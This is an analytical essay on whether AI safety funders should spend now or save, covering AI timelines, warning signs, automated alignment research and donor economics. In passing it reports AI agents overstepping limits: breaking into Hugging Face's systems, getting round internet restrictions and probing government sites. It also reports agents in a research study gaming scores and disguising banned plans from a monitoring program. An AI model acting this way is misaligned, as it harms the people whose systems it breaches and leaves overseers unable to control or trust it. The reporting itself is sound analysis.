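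Ord warns against two ways of misusing this uncertainty. One is to pick whichever date is convenient because the experts cannot rule it out. He compares an official who does this to a mayor who hears of a 20 per cent chance that the local volcano will erupt next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the uncertainty is resolved. Ord thinks that won't happen until the events themselves do, when only crude reactions are possible. If he is right, a funder who holds money until the date is known will probably hold it too long.

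He recommends hedging. People are least prepared for early AI, so the whole portfolio of work should favour it somewhat more than the probabilities alone suggest. On the averaged forecast above, transformative AI has a 39 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2029. If the funder with 100 million dollars were the only one in the field, they would follow Ord's rule by putting more than 39 million into work that produces results by then and keeping a substantial share for work that takes longer.

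A single funder is only part of the portfolio, however, so it should look at what other donors leave out. Ord thinks governments and universities hedge too little against early AI. He suspects that people already working on AI safety may hedge so much that they are betting on an early date, although he admits he can't see the whole portfolio. If he is right, an extra dollar from a safety funder may do more in the neglected later scenarios, for instance by founding a research field. He gives the example of Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income. Seventeen years later, more than 10,000 people had joined.

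For work aimed at later dates, Ord would also be less willing to compromise to please whoever now runs the companies and the government, since they may no longer be in charge by 2035. He would avoid claims that will look foolish if AI arrives late. He expected some people to treat the end of 2027 as the point when *AI 2027* failed, even though its authors meant it as an illustration.

After METR's report, Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion from much shorter timeline forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case nothing decisive happens that year. Spending everything in 2027 would leave no fallback, and giving away only 5 per cent by the end of 2029 would come close to needing too much time.

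### Recognising a warning

A forecast of when AI will arrive doesn't measure how much warning people will get. AI could arrive in 2040 after a single month of clear signs, or in 2028 after two years of them. Real warnings have been unclear and slow, unlike the fire alarm in Cook and Corlouer's model.

Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed this threshold, but agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's reviewers as saying that the public version of Anthropic's report in August understated the acceleration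 then under way.

Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen in current models. A day earlier, it had published a safety document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold. If the July models had crossed the threshold, the company took nearly four months to acknowledge a warning it had designed itself, by which time nearly two-thirds of a six-month warning period would have passed.

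Outsiders were further behind, because the acceleration was clearest in models Anthropic had not released. Donors can shorten that delay by funding independent evaluators with access to such models. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses and relies on donations. In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI has since announced a version of the same arrangement.

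People who have read the same report still disagree about whether it is a warning. Lifland said he was very worried that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned, in Mowshowitz's account, that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months if progress continues at this rate. Naam sees a widening gap between such forecasts and real-world data. Funders have to decide how much money to release based on this kind of evidence, since better evidence may come too late to use.

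### How fast people reacted in 2026

The events of July 2026 show how long people take to act once a warning is hard to deny. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. The table counts days from the end of the attack.

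| Step | Date | Days after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face discloses the attack | 16 July | 3 |
| OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible | 20 July | 7 |
| OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | 18 August | 36 |
| METR publishes an independent investigation | 26 August | 44 |
| Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower progress | 12 September | 61 |
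| OpenAI has announced a much wider pause | by 25 September | 74 |
| Six technology companies sign the White House accord | 29 September | 78 |
| Amodei asks Congress for a speed limit on AI that builds AI | 30 November | 140 |

The technical response was quick. OpenAI traced the attack in a week, and METR published its investigation a little over five weeks after that. A few people could take these steps without anyone else's consent.

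The pauses took longer and did not last. The first, which Axios reported on 18 August, covered only training meant for deployment. By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution, having announced on 7 August that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. The wider September pause covered all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traces it to a new incident on 20 September, in which an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, while the Associated Press ties it to summer incidents in which agents probed American government websites. On either account, the July attack alone did not cause it. According to *2027*, by therandomarchivist, OpenAI had released a new model, Astra 6.2, by mid-November and rated it "High" for its ability to improve AI.

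AI companies were quicker to support restraint than to practise it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September appeal, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump opposed it. Google then released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and put general releases of new frontier models on hold. Amodei says no safety or security incident caused the delay, though his worry about AI building its own successors is part of the debate over restraint.

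Government moved slowest on binding rules. The White House accord of 29 September took eleven weeks and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Two months later Amodei was still asking Congress for legislation, and in late November senators were still calling for action, as Mowshowitz's *AI #196* notes. The same post mentions a new national policy on screening orders for DNA and similar material. That policy improves resilience to biological attack, but it has no evident connection with the events of July.

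The same pattern appeared in early December, when American security agencies and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers could not break. Their warning came after advances that Mowshowitz's *AI #197* presents as a sign of what AI may soon do to existing defences. The joint statements came quickly, but replacing encryption in the world's software will take far longer, as the slow upgrade of PHP suggests.

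None of the steps in the table was a grant, so they are only indirect evidence of how fast a donor could move. A foundation doesn't need anyone else's approval, so it could match OpenAI's pace if it had grantees ready. A donor whose plan depends on a new law, or on rival companies acting together, should allow much more than five months.

### How likely is a usable warning?

Here, a warning is usable if evidence that most donors would accept appears at least six months before the danger. Six months is long enough to produce ventilators or renew a readiness contract, but too short for most vaccines.

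In a gradual takeoff, a reasonable range for the chance of such a warning is 60 to 90 per cent. Weaker systems do visible harm first, as they did in July, and companies can react within weeks. The main reason not to go higher is that recognition may come late. Losing four months out of two years does little damage, but particular dangers, such as a new kind of cyber attack, may still arrive with much less notice than the takeoff as a whole.

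In a sudden takeoff the range is more like 5 to 30 per cent. The takeoff itself lasts weeks, so any usable warning has to come from earlier signs, and METR's report may be one. If a takeover attempt came in June 2027, a donor who had treated the report as an alarm on the day it appeared would have had seven months' warning. Few donors will commit most of their money because of one company's partly redacted data, and those who wait for stronger proof would probably have only weeks. At 30 per cent, money held back would need to grow about 23-fold in the sudden case, instead of 70-fold, to justify the wait.

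Rules could lengthen the warning. Anthropic now keeps any newly trained model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, with an exception for safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. With a 90-day wait, AI could help build at most about four successive generations of models a year. A takeoff that might otherwise take weeks would then last many months, if developers, including those in China, obeyed the rule.

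All these ranges are judgements based on only one serious incident, one outside assessment of one company, and a few months in which people were already worried about AI. Nobody has yet seen the danger itself, so there is no case in which to measure how long before it the warning comes. A funder could reasonably defend 40 per cent for the gradual case or 50 per cent for the sudden one, and should check that a plan still makes sense at those figures.

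## Whether later money can buy alignment research

A funder who saves money for the warning period could spend it on AI labour instead of masks or patches. Whether that works depends on u, the chance that the AI agents doing the research are capable and trustworthy, which the break-even model set at 0.5. During 2026 several groups tested AI agents as researchers, and the agents did far better on work a computer could score than on work a person had to judge. MacAskill's case for holding money also assumes that a philanthropist can buy the agents' time during the warning period.

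### Problems with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in language models, one at a time. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to carry out harmful requests).

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public tests. The agents could see each other's scores and code, and could keep trying for up to 48 hours. The rules barred them from copying the behaviour of a stronger model or using test questions,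 and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

The score for each test is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the training covers:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that passes 60 per cent of a test before training and 90 per cent afterwards has closed 75 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across the tests, which is zero if any one test shows no improvement.

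They made progress on all ten faults, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic, where two of the three researchers worked. The best methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while six researchers closed an average of 20 per cent. This overstates the agents' advantage, because their best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

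Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison between agents and people. The people submitted one idea and never saw its score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Researchers at the leading companies might also have done better with more time and stronger incentives. The result is better evidence that agents can search through many methods cheaply than that they outperform people. An agent cost about 4 dollars an hour in model usage, and a human researcher cost 150 dollars an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about 130 dollars, plus the cost of the chips, while one person's eight hours cost 1,200 dollars.

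At those prices, a funder has no reason to wait for an intelligence explosion before buying this kind of work. The agents are limited more by a lack of good tests than by a lack of money.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the alignment of a version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet was working towards the same kind of audit that produced the final score, so the comparison probably favours it. Nobody tested whether the gains would last through long further training on other tasks.

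A monitoring program and a follow-up review found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan from the program that approved its methods. None of the reported results came from these 39 attempts. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying hard to escape detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

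### Questions without one

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research that cannot be scored automatically. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, which is close to alignment research, and the other was about detecting when a model is working on data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and time on rented chips to write a paper good enough for the conference. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version.

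The agents did all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, even though nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents gave up on good ideas too early. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but they dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small and weak tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Each agent also had a reviewing program that raised many of the objections the human authors later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of changing the research. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so a bigger budget would not have helped.

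Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol with different software, failed in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

OpenAI's account of its own staff fits both experiments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that in September the company said it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. For every eight hours of human work, its agents log 3.1 workdays. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to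 agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

In newer figures reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the agents finished 46 per cent of tasks of that length without human help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent, so about two-thirds still failed or needed a person. If the share keeps rising at the same pace, agents will finish half of these longer tasks alone by about March 2027, though two data points are weak evidence of a trend.

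The rate also varies with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the software that serves models to users. OpenAI's researchers also found that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took a lot of effort to correct.

### Which research speeds up first

AI labour may become good at making AI more powerful before it becomes good at alignment research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will speed up tenfold before safety research does. The forecaster scored five areas of each kind of research from 1 to 10 on seven weighted factors, combining personal judgement with ratings from three AI models. A higher score means that AI labour should speed the work up more easily. The table averages the scores across the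 five areas of each kind.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Short of labour, not computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering, not new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies want to automate it | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little to fear from sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Plenty of data to learn from | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
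| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

The two groups overlap. Tests for dangerous abilities (5.93) and AI control (5.78) score above improvements to pre-training (5.37), the first stage of training, which needs enormous computing power. Alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.04, because it depends on insight and progress is hard to judge.

Most of the gap between the averages for safety and capabilities research comes from feedback. If safety research had equally clear feedback and nothing else changed, the gap would shrink from 1.24 to about 0.06. Safety research has the advantage of needing less computing power, but the weight on that factor would have to more than double to close the gap by itself.

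The scores are estimates by one forecaster, who spent about a week on them and asks readers to take them lightly. One commenter noticed that the forecast assumes capabilities research needs little taste or creativity. The invention of the transformer is a counterexample to that assumption. The forecaster agreed that the conclusion matters much less if AGI comes from a new approach instead of improvements to current models.

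### Can anyone check the work?

In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks "we have a real shot" at doing it safely. He would aim first for AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts, which he considers much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence. He also expects any AI capable of causing a loss of control to be capable of research at that level. If so, somebody will probably have such a system for at least some time before that danger arises. People would then have to get honest, careful work out of it, perhaps in little time.

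Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, which people can check by experiment like ordinary science, from conceptual research, which they can check only by thinking about it. He is more optimistic about automating the empirical kind. These automated researchers could then run many experiments on ways of checking conceptual research. He also lists practical obstacles, including too few examples of good alignment research to learn from, and too little time, computing power and staff.

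In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute see problems in the empirical work too, even when the agents have no hidden aims. Nobody can safely release a powerful system to see whether it does harm, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the real system. People often get these judgments wrong. Training an AI on human approval then teaches it to make the mistakes that reviewers miss, and these errors may look so unlike human ones that even experienced reviewers overlook them.

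Combining the results is risky as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company starts with an even chance that its new model is secretly working against it. Ten studies each halve the odds. If the studies are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose all ten rest on one assumption about how models behave, and there is still a 10 per cent chance that it is false, in which case the studies show nothing. The chance is then

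0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 5 per cent,

or about fifty times higher, even though nobody made a mistake in any single study. Agents that share the same training are more likely than a varied group of people to share such an assumption.

Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mainly about how much alignment research people can check well enough. A recent failure supports the more cautious view. Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models and reported that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for those behaviours, which fits the pattern in Chen's study. Agents can help to fix a fault only after someone has identified and measured it.

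A single value for u therefore hides a large difference. If u is 0.8 for faults that already have good tests and 0.2 for research that people struggle to judge, money held for later must grow 1.75-fold for the first and sevenfold for the second in the middle case. Both values of u are guesses.

### Does safety work speed up once the system exists?

A funder might accept all this and still wait, expecting research to go much faster once scientists have the dangerous system to work with. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) includes this idea in a model of when to launch superintelligence, judged by the interests of people alive today. In the model, safety research advances at a moderate pace before AGI. When AGI is ready, researchers can study the real system and use its abilities in their work, so progress is very rapid for weeks or months and fast for about another year.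 It then returns to roughly its earlier pace for several years before becoming very slow. Bostrom calls the early burst a "safety windfall".

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to pause for some months or a few years after AGI is ready, and in some it is best to hurry towards AGI to reach the windfall sooner. But the model assumes the windfall. Bostrom gives reasons for it but no measurements, and the recommended pauses follow from it, so they can't count as evidence that it will happen.

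The evidence so far is mixed. Sonnet 5's quick progress on an unfinished Opus 4.8 shows that direct access to a system can help a lot with faults people already know how to measure. But Anthropic's audits missed serious misalignment even with direct access to the real models.

Researchers also need time to benefit from the windfall. A two-week pause, the length of OpenAI's first in 2026, would cover only the start of Bostrom's fastest phase. The first to benefit would be researchers who can use the system, and most of them would work for the company that built it.

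### What money may not buy

Outsiders could not have bought access to the unfinished version of Opus 4.8 that Sonnet 5 worked on. The exception for safety work in Anthropic's 14-day rule mainly helps the company's own staff. The forecaster who predicts a tenfold speed-up suggests that companies use each new model for safety research for a month before using it for capabilities. A donor can support that policy but can't require it. Late money would most help outside groups that already have access, such as METR.

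Companies may not choose to put much AI labour into safety. They now assign only a small share of their many capable employees to alignment, and may well divide AI workers the same way. A company that says in 2026 that it has to keep advancing capabilities to stay ahead of its rivals can say the same in 2029. But a constant 5 per cent of a much larger workforce might be enough, particularly if alignment research needs less computing power than capabilities research. Companies also have commercial reasons to fix some faults, such as a model that obeys instructions hidden in a web page.

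There is a little evidence from OpenAI that companies can shift effort towards safety. TechRadar reports that the company's documented contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any of its research categories. The rise came from new recruits and staff who moved from other work. The figure is OpenAI's own, and it doesn't show what share of the company's AI labour goes to safety.

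**Computing time.** OpenAI's figures show how quickly the best users of agents can spend money on them. In mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was spending a little over 600 dollars a day on them, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI's estimate for October was 2,400 dollars a day for the median researcher and 23,000 for one at the 90th percentile. Over 250 working days, the October rates come to 600,000 dollars and 5.75 million dollars. A fund of 100 million dollars would cover a year of agent use for about 167 researchers at the median rate or 17 at the higher rate, not counting salaries.

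The price of a given level of AI ability is falling fast, but in an emergency a funder will want the best models, and so will everyone else. A company short of chips may keep its best system for its own researchers. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease, according to Help Net Security.

A shortage of computing power may slow safety research less than capabilities research. Chen's agents needed only one chip for half an hour per attempt, so they could try hundreds of ideas. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a model works by itself for days, and studying it would require many long runs. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. A funder could reserve computing time in advance, much as governments pay vaccine makers to keep factories ready, but this would not give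 researchers the right to run somebody else's unreleased model.

**People who can judge the results.** Chen's agents wrote 1,601 short papers, one for each method. A reviewer who spent half a day on each would need more than three working years. The researchers avoided most of this work by using tests to judge the results. Where there is no test, the work needs people like the reviewers in Kirgis's experiment, who had worked on their questions for months. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, since each needed an expert and days of review. The safety field is already short of senior researchers, and in an emergency they would be needed for many other things.

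### Early spending that makes AI labour more useful

The forecast suggests that money should go first to clearer feedback. Benchmarks turn a vague worry into something agents can work on, but each fault needs more than one. When Chen and colleagues let the agents train against a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so they used three to five. Tests also become too easy as models improve. A set of tests funded in 2026 may be useless in 2029, so it is safer to fund a team that keeps making new ones. As a rough guide to the price, Founders Pledge gave FAR.AI 500,000 dollars for more tests. Ten million dollars would pay for twenty grants of that size.

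*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces faults such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help, and its code is public. Anthropic has also published the software behind Chen's study. A funder could pay engineers to adapt such tools to other safety problems and connect them to each new model as it comes out. The forecaster is most excited about this kind of work because it reveals what goes wrong, but admits that the same tools may speed up capabilities research.

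Writing detailed research proposals for future AI to carry out looks less promising, at least for problems where results can be scored. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and 30 without them, and both sets did about equally well. Proposals might help more with open questions, where Kirgis's agents chose badly, but nobody has tested that. Researchers could also publish their notes and failed experiments to give future AI systems more examples to learn from.

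Reviewers take the longest to prepare. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could start now because they use research with known results. In one, a team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team uses AI to help find them. In another, non-experts judge work that experts have already checked, to show which review methods help most. Such experiments would train people and show how much to trust the results.

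If a funder spends a tenth of the money on this preparation, the rest must become useful enough to make up for it, which takes an increase of more than a ninth. For research that is hard to judge, this means raising u from 0.2 to just over 0.22. That is a small improvement to expect from better tests and trained reviewers, but money alone can't produce it in the last six months. A person who starts learning to judge alignment research in 2026 may be ready by 2029, but one who starts after the alarm will still be learning when the agents' papers arrive.

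## Whether waiting pays once other donors are counted

Even if late money can buy good alignment research, a donor who waits would be one buyer among many, and most of the others would have grown richer on the same shares. Manifund made this its main objection to MacAskill's draft in August 2026, and argued that a large donor should give away 30 to 50 per cent by the end of 2029 instead of 5 per cent.

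Few people who expect an intelligence explosion by 2029 keep their savings in cash. Much of the money that may one day go to AI safety belongs to people who work at AI companies or invested in them early, so it already grows with AI shares. A donor who waits and holds AI shares gets the same growth and ends up with no more money relative to them. Many of these people couldn't yet sell their shares in August, so money for AI safety was scarcer then than it would be later.

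Manifund adds that new organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust. It also thinks donors need practice, and doubts that anyone can go quickly from small gifts to huge ones and do it well. In the world MacAskill describes, where AI systems do the work and perhaps run the foundation, Manifund thinks people will already have lost influence. It would rather expand the use of AI for good purposes while people still have some control over it. That objection is stronger against letting an AI run a foundation than against saving, since a donor who waits until 2029 can still choose to pay people.

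Manifund also disputes that present opportunities total only hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It cites the 20 billion dollars it expects to be spent on the 2026 American elections, and the value of having wise leaders in office during an intelligence explosion. But heavy spending on elections doesn't show that another billion would change who wins, and American law bars private foundations from paying for campaigns. Manifund also has an interest in donors giving early, because it suggests giving 100 million dollars to its own regranting programme.

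### A billion dollars now, or ten billion later

Manifund describes a donor who could give 1 billion dollars this year and supply half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, the 100 billion dollars a year that Manifund expects from AI fortunes will also have grown tenfold. The donor's 10 billion would then be 1 per cent of a trillion-dollar yearly flow. If impact is proportional to a donor's share of total funding, waiting cuts this donor's impact fiftyfold.

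Investment returns do none of the damage here, because the donor and the others earn the same tenfold gain. The damage comes from the jump from 1 billion a year to 100 billion, as people who are rich on paper become able to give. Manifund gives no source for the 100 billion. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that the leading American AI firms could add at least 37 billion a year in intended giving, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Her estimate covers every cause, from malaria to animal welfare. The result of the example changes a great deal with this number:

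| Other donors' giving in the later year | Share supplied by a donor with 10 billion |
|---|---|
| 2 billion | 83% |
| 10 billion | 50% |
| 37 billion | 21% |
| 100 billion | 9% |
| 1 trillion | 1% |

Waiting beats the 50 per cent available now only if other donors' yearly giving grows less than tenfold.

Measuring impact by a donor's share assumes that each year has a fixed amount of good to do, divided equally among that year's dollars. For small donors, this matches the 1/x rule. For a donor as large as Manifund's, it understates the loss from waiting, because the logarithmic rule gives a gain of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 now and ln 1.01 ≈ 0.01 later, about a seventyfold difference.

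The assumption fails in several situations. If the later billions go to other causes, they don't compete with an alignment grant, so only spending in the same field should count toward the total. If donors can later hire as many good AI researchers as they want, a dollar buys the same amount of work however much others spend. That work may still matter less, because the easiest problems are solved first. The assumption also treats every year as equally important, whereas MacAskill expects more of the important decisions to come during the intelligence explosion.

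The money expected from other donors may also not arrive. When Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX money reached the safety field, people left their jobs to start organisations. Within months the money was gone, and more people were competing for the same amount of funding as before. The Anthropic founders' pledges aren't legally binding. A funder who starts a new organisation in 2026, expecting richer donors to take over its funding in 2028, may have to keep paying or let it close.

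MacAskill and Davidson themselves raised crowding out in their Forethought conversation, and their closest thing to an answer is that AI workers would end the hiring bottleneck.

### Thirty times more money than organisations can use

Earlier in 2026, before Manifund's reply, the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had made estimates for the safety field alone. He thought nearly 100 billion dollars was available for AI safety philanthropy, mostly from Anthropic's founders, staff and investors, while someone whose judgement he respects put it at 40 billion. AI safety nonprofits were spending about 1 billion a year. The remaining opportunities were good but several times worse than the average grant, because funders had already funded the best ones. Doubling yearly spending would roughly halve the value of the last dollar again, in line with the 1/x rule.

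He also claimed that a good investor can expect to more than double money each year. If so, a fund that pays out 1 billion a year for eight years needs only about 2 billion at the start, because

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/128 ≈ 2.

He concluded that the field had about thirty times more money than its organisations could use. (His advice to spend sooner doesn't depend on the claim about returns.)

Stein-Perlman expected yearly spending to reach about $2 billion by the time Anthropic's staff could sell. That alone would make waiting no better or worse than spending now, since a saved dollar would double while the value of the last dollar spent would halve. But spending in 2026 comes out ahead because the field is still short of cash, and later it will have more money than its organisations can use up. He added the condition that the funder will receive some of the later money or has interests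 closely tied to the people who will. A donor whose aims nobody else shares can't count on others to pay for them later.

He still thought the rest could possibly go to AI labour. During an intelligence explosion, funders could buy computing time for AI systems to do safety work, which might absorb almost any sum. He called this very uncertain, and added that even if AI labour matters a lot, funders might not be able to spend the equivalent of 10 billion of today's dollars on it effectively. The two views are compatible because an extra 2 billion spent by the field in 2027 would leave 98 per cent of the 100 billion for AI labour. He also considered saving to buy control of distant galaxies after an intelligence explosion, if property rights survive it. He thought this was worse than making safety grants now, even for an investor whose share of the world's wealth grew a hundredfold.

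Stein-Perlman's figures can also be used to check the percentages in dispute. If the whole field followed MacAskill's draft and spent 5 per cent of 100 billion by the end of 2029, it would spend about 1.7 billion a year, up from 1 billion in 2026. Manifund's 30 to 50 per cent would mean 10 to 17 billion a year. Under the halving rule, the last dollar would then do between a tenth and a seventeenth as much good as the last dollar in 2026. Stein-Perlman's numbers therefore fit something much closer to MacAskill's draft, at least for the field as a whole, even though his advice to spend faster sounds like Manifund's. If only 40 billion were available, Manifund's range would be 4 to 7 billion a year, still a very steep rise.

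The funder with 100 million dollars doesn't face this problem. Spending 30 to 50 per cent of that money over three years would add between 1 and 1.7 per cent to the field's yearly total, too little to lower the value of the last dollar spent.

There is some evidence that returns diminish more slowly than Stein-Perlman thinks. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team roughly tripled its staff between 2024 and 2025, and its grants rose from 40 million dollars to over 140 million. Under the 1/x rule, the last dollar should have been worth about 70 per cent less, but Julian Hazell, who works there, reported that the distribution of impact per dollar stayed about the same. Good proposals had probably been waiting for someone to read them. Hazell guessed that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously assessed AI safety grants, and in late 2025 just three of them handled the team's whole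 budget.

He is judging his own employer's grants, so his claim deserves some caution. If he is right, a shortage of assessors will also slow spending when much more money arrives later. At the same 47 million dollars a year per assessor, a field spending 10 billion dollars a year would need more than 200 assessors. Training assessors in 2026 would help funders whether they give early or wait.

### What the large donors could spend in December 2026

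In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience. It gave no time frame, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026 OpenAI announced that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year across four areas, including early money towards the $25 billion. By December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the New York Times report relayed by 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). It gave about $41 million in all of 2025.

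Less than the full billion went to AI resilience in those months, because the total also covers health, jobs and community work. For example, 50 million went to 163 local nonprofits, which OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes as community services, arts organisations and journalism. The Foundation also uses "resilience" more broadly than most of the literature. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists improving model safety, making tools safer for young users, and preparing for both natural and AI-enabled biological threats. A funder hoping the Foundation will pay for alignment or pandemic defences would need to find out which of these it plans to fund, and when.

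The Foundation's holdings were worth about 167 billion dollars at the end of 2025, with 140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and 26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A billion in eight months is 1.5 billion a year, or 0.9 per cent of those holdings. The largest charity in the United States was therefore giving money away more slowly than MacAskill's 5 per cent by the end of 2029 would require.

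Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at 83 dollars each. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), most holders must wait up to 180 days to sell, until mid-May 2027, and the co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5 per cent must wait up to a year. Staff other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day.

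Anthropic's seven founders have promised 80 per cent of their shares, worth 112 billion dollars at the listing price. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays a TechCrunch estimate that staff have pledged about 23 billion and that the company will add about 53 billion in matching shares, three for one for longer-serving staff. The remaining 80 billion of the 156 billion total belongs to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company controls. The fund's first announced commitment was 200 million dollars to study AI's effect on workers, and The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* reports that its shares cannot be used for political donations or lobbying. The fund therefore won't crowd out early political giving, which Stein-Perlman thinks American donors should prefer to giving to nonprofits.

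Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that the grantmaker might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to the new wealth. That month it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds health and poverty charities, to $1 billion because it expected much more money for this kind of work later. Here a large donor is applying Manifund's reasoning to a different cause.

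| Source | Size | Limits on spending in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 167 billion (end of 2025) | about 1.5 billion a year approved |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | 112 billion | locked for up to a year, to November 2027 |
| Anthropic staff pledges and match | 76 billion | mostly locked until about May 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 80 billion | 200 million committed |
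| Coefficient Giving | about 2 billion a year | wants to spend faster |

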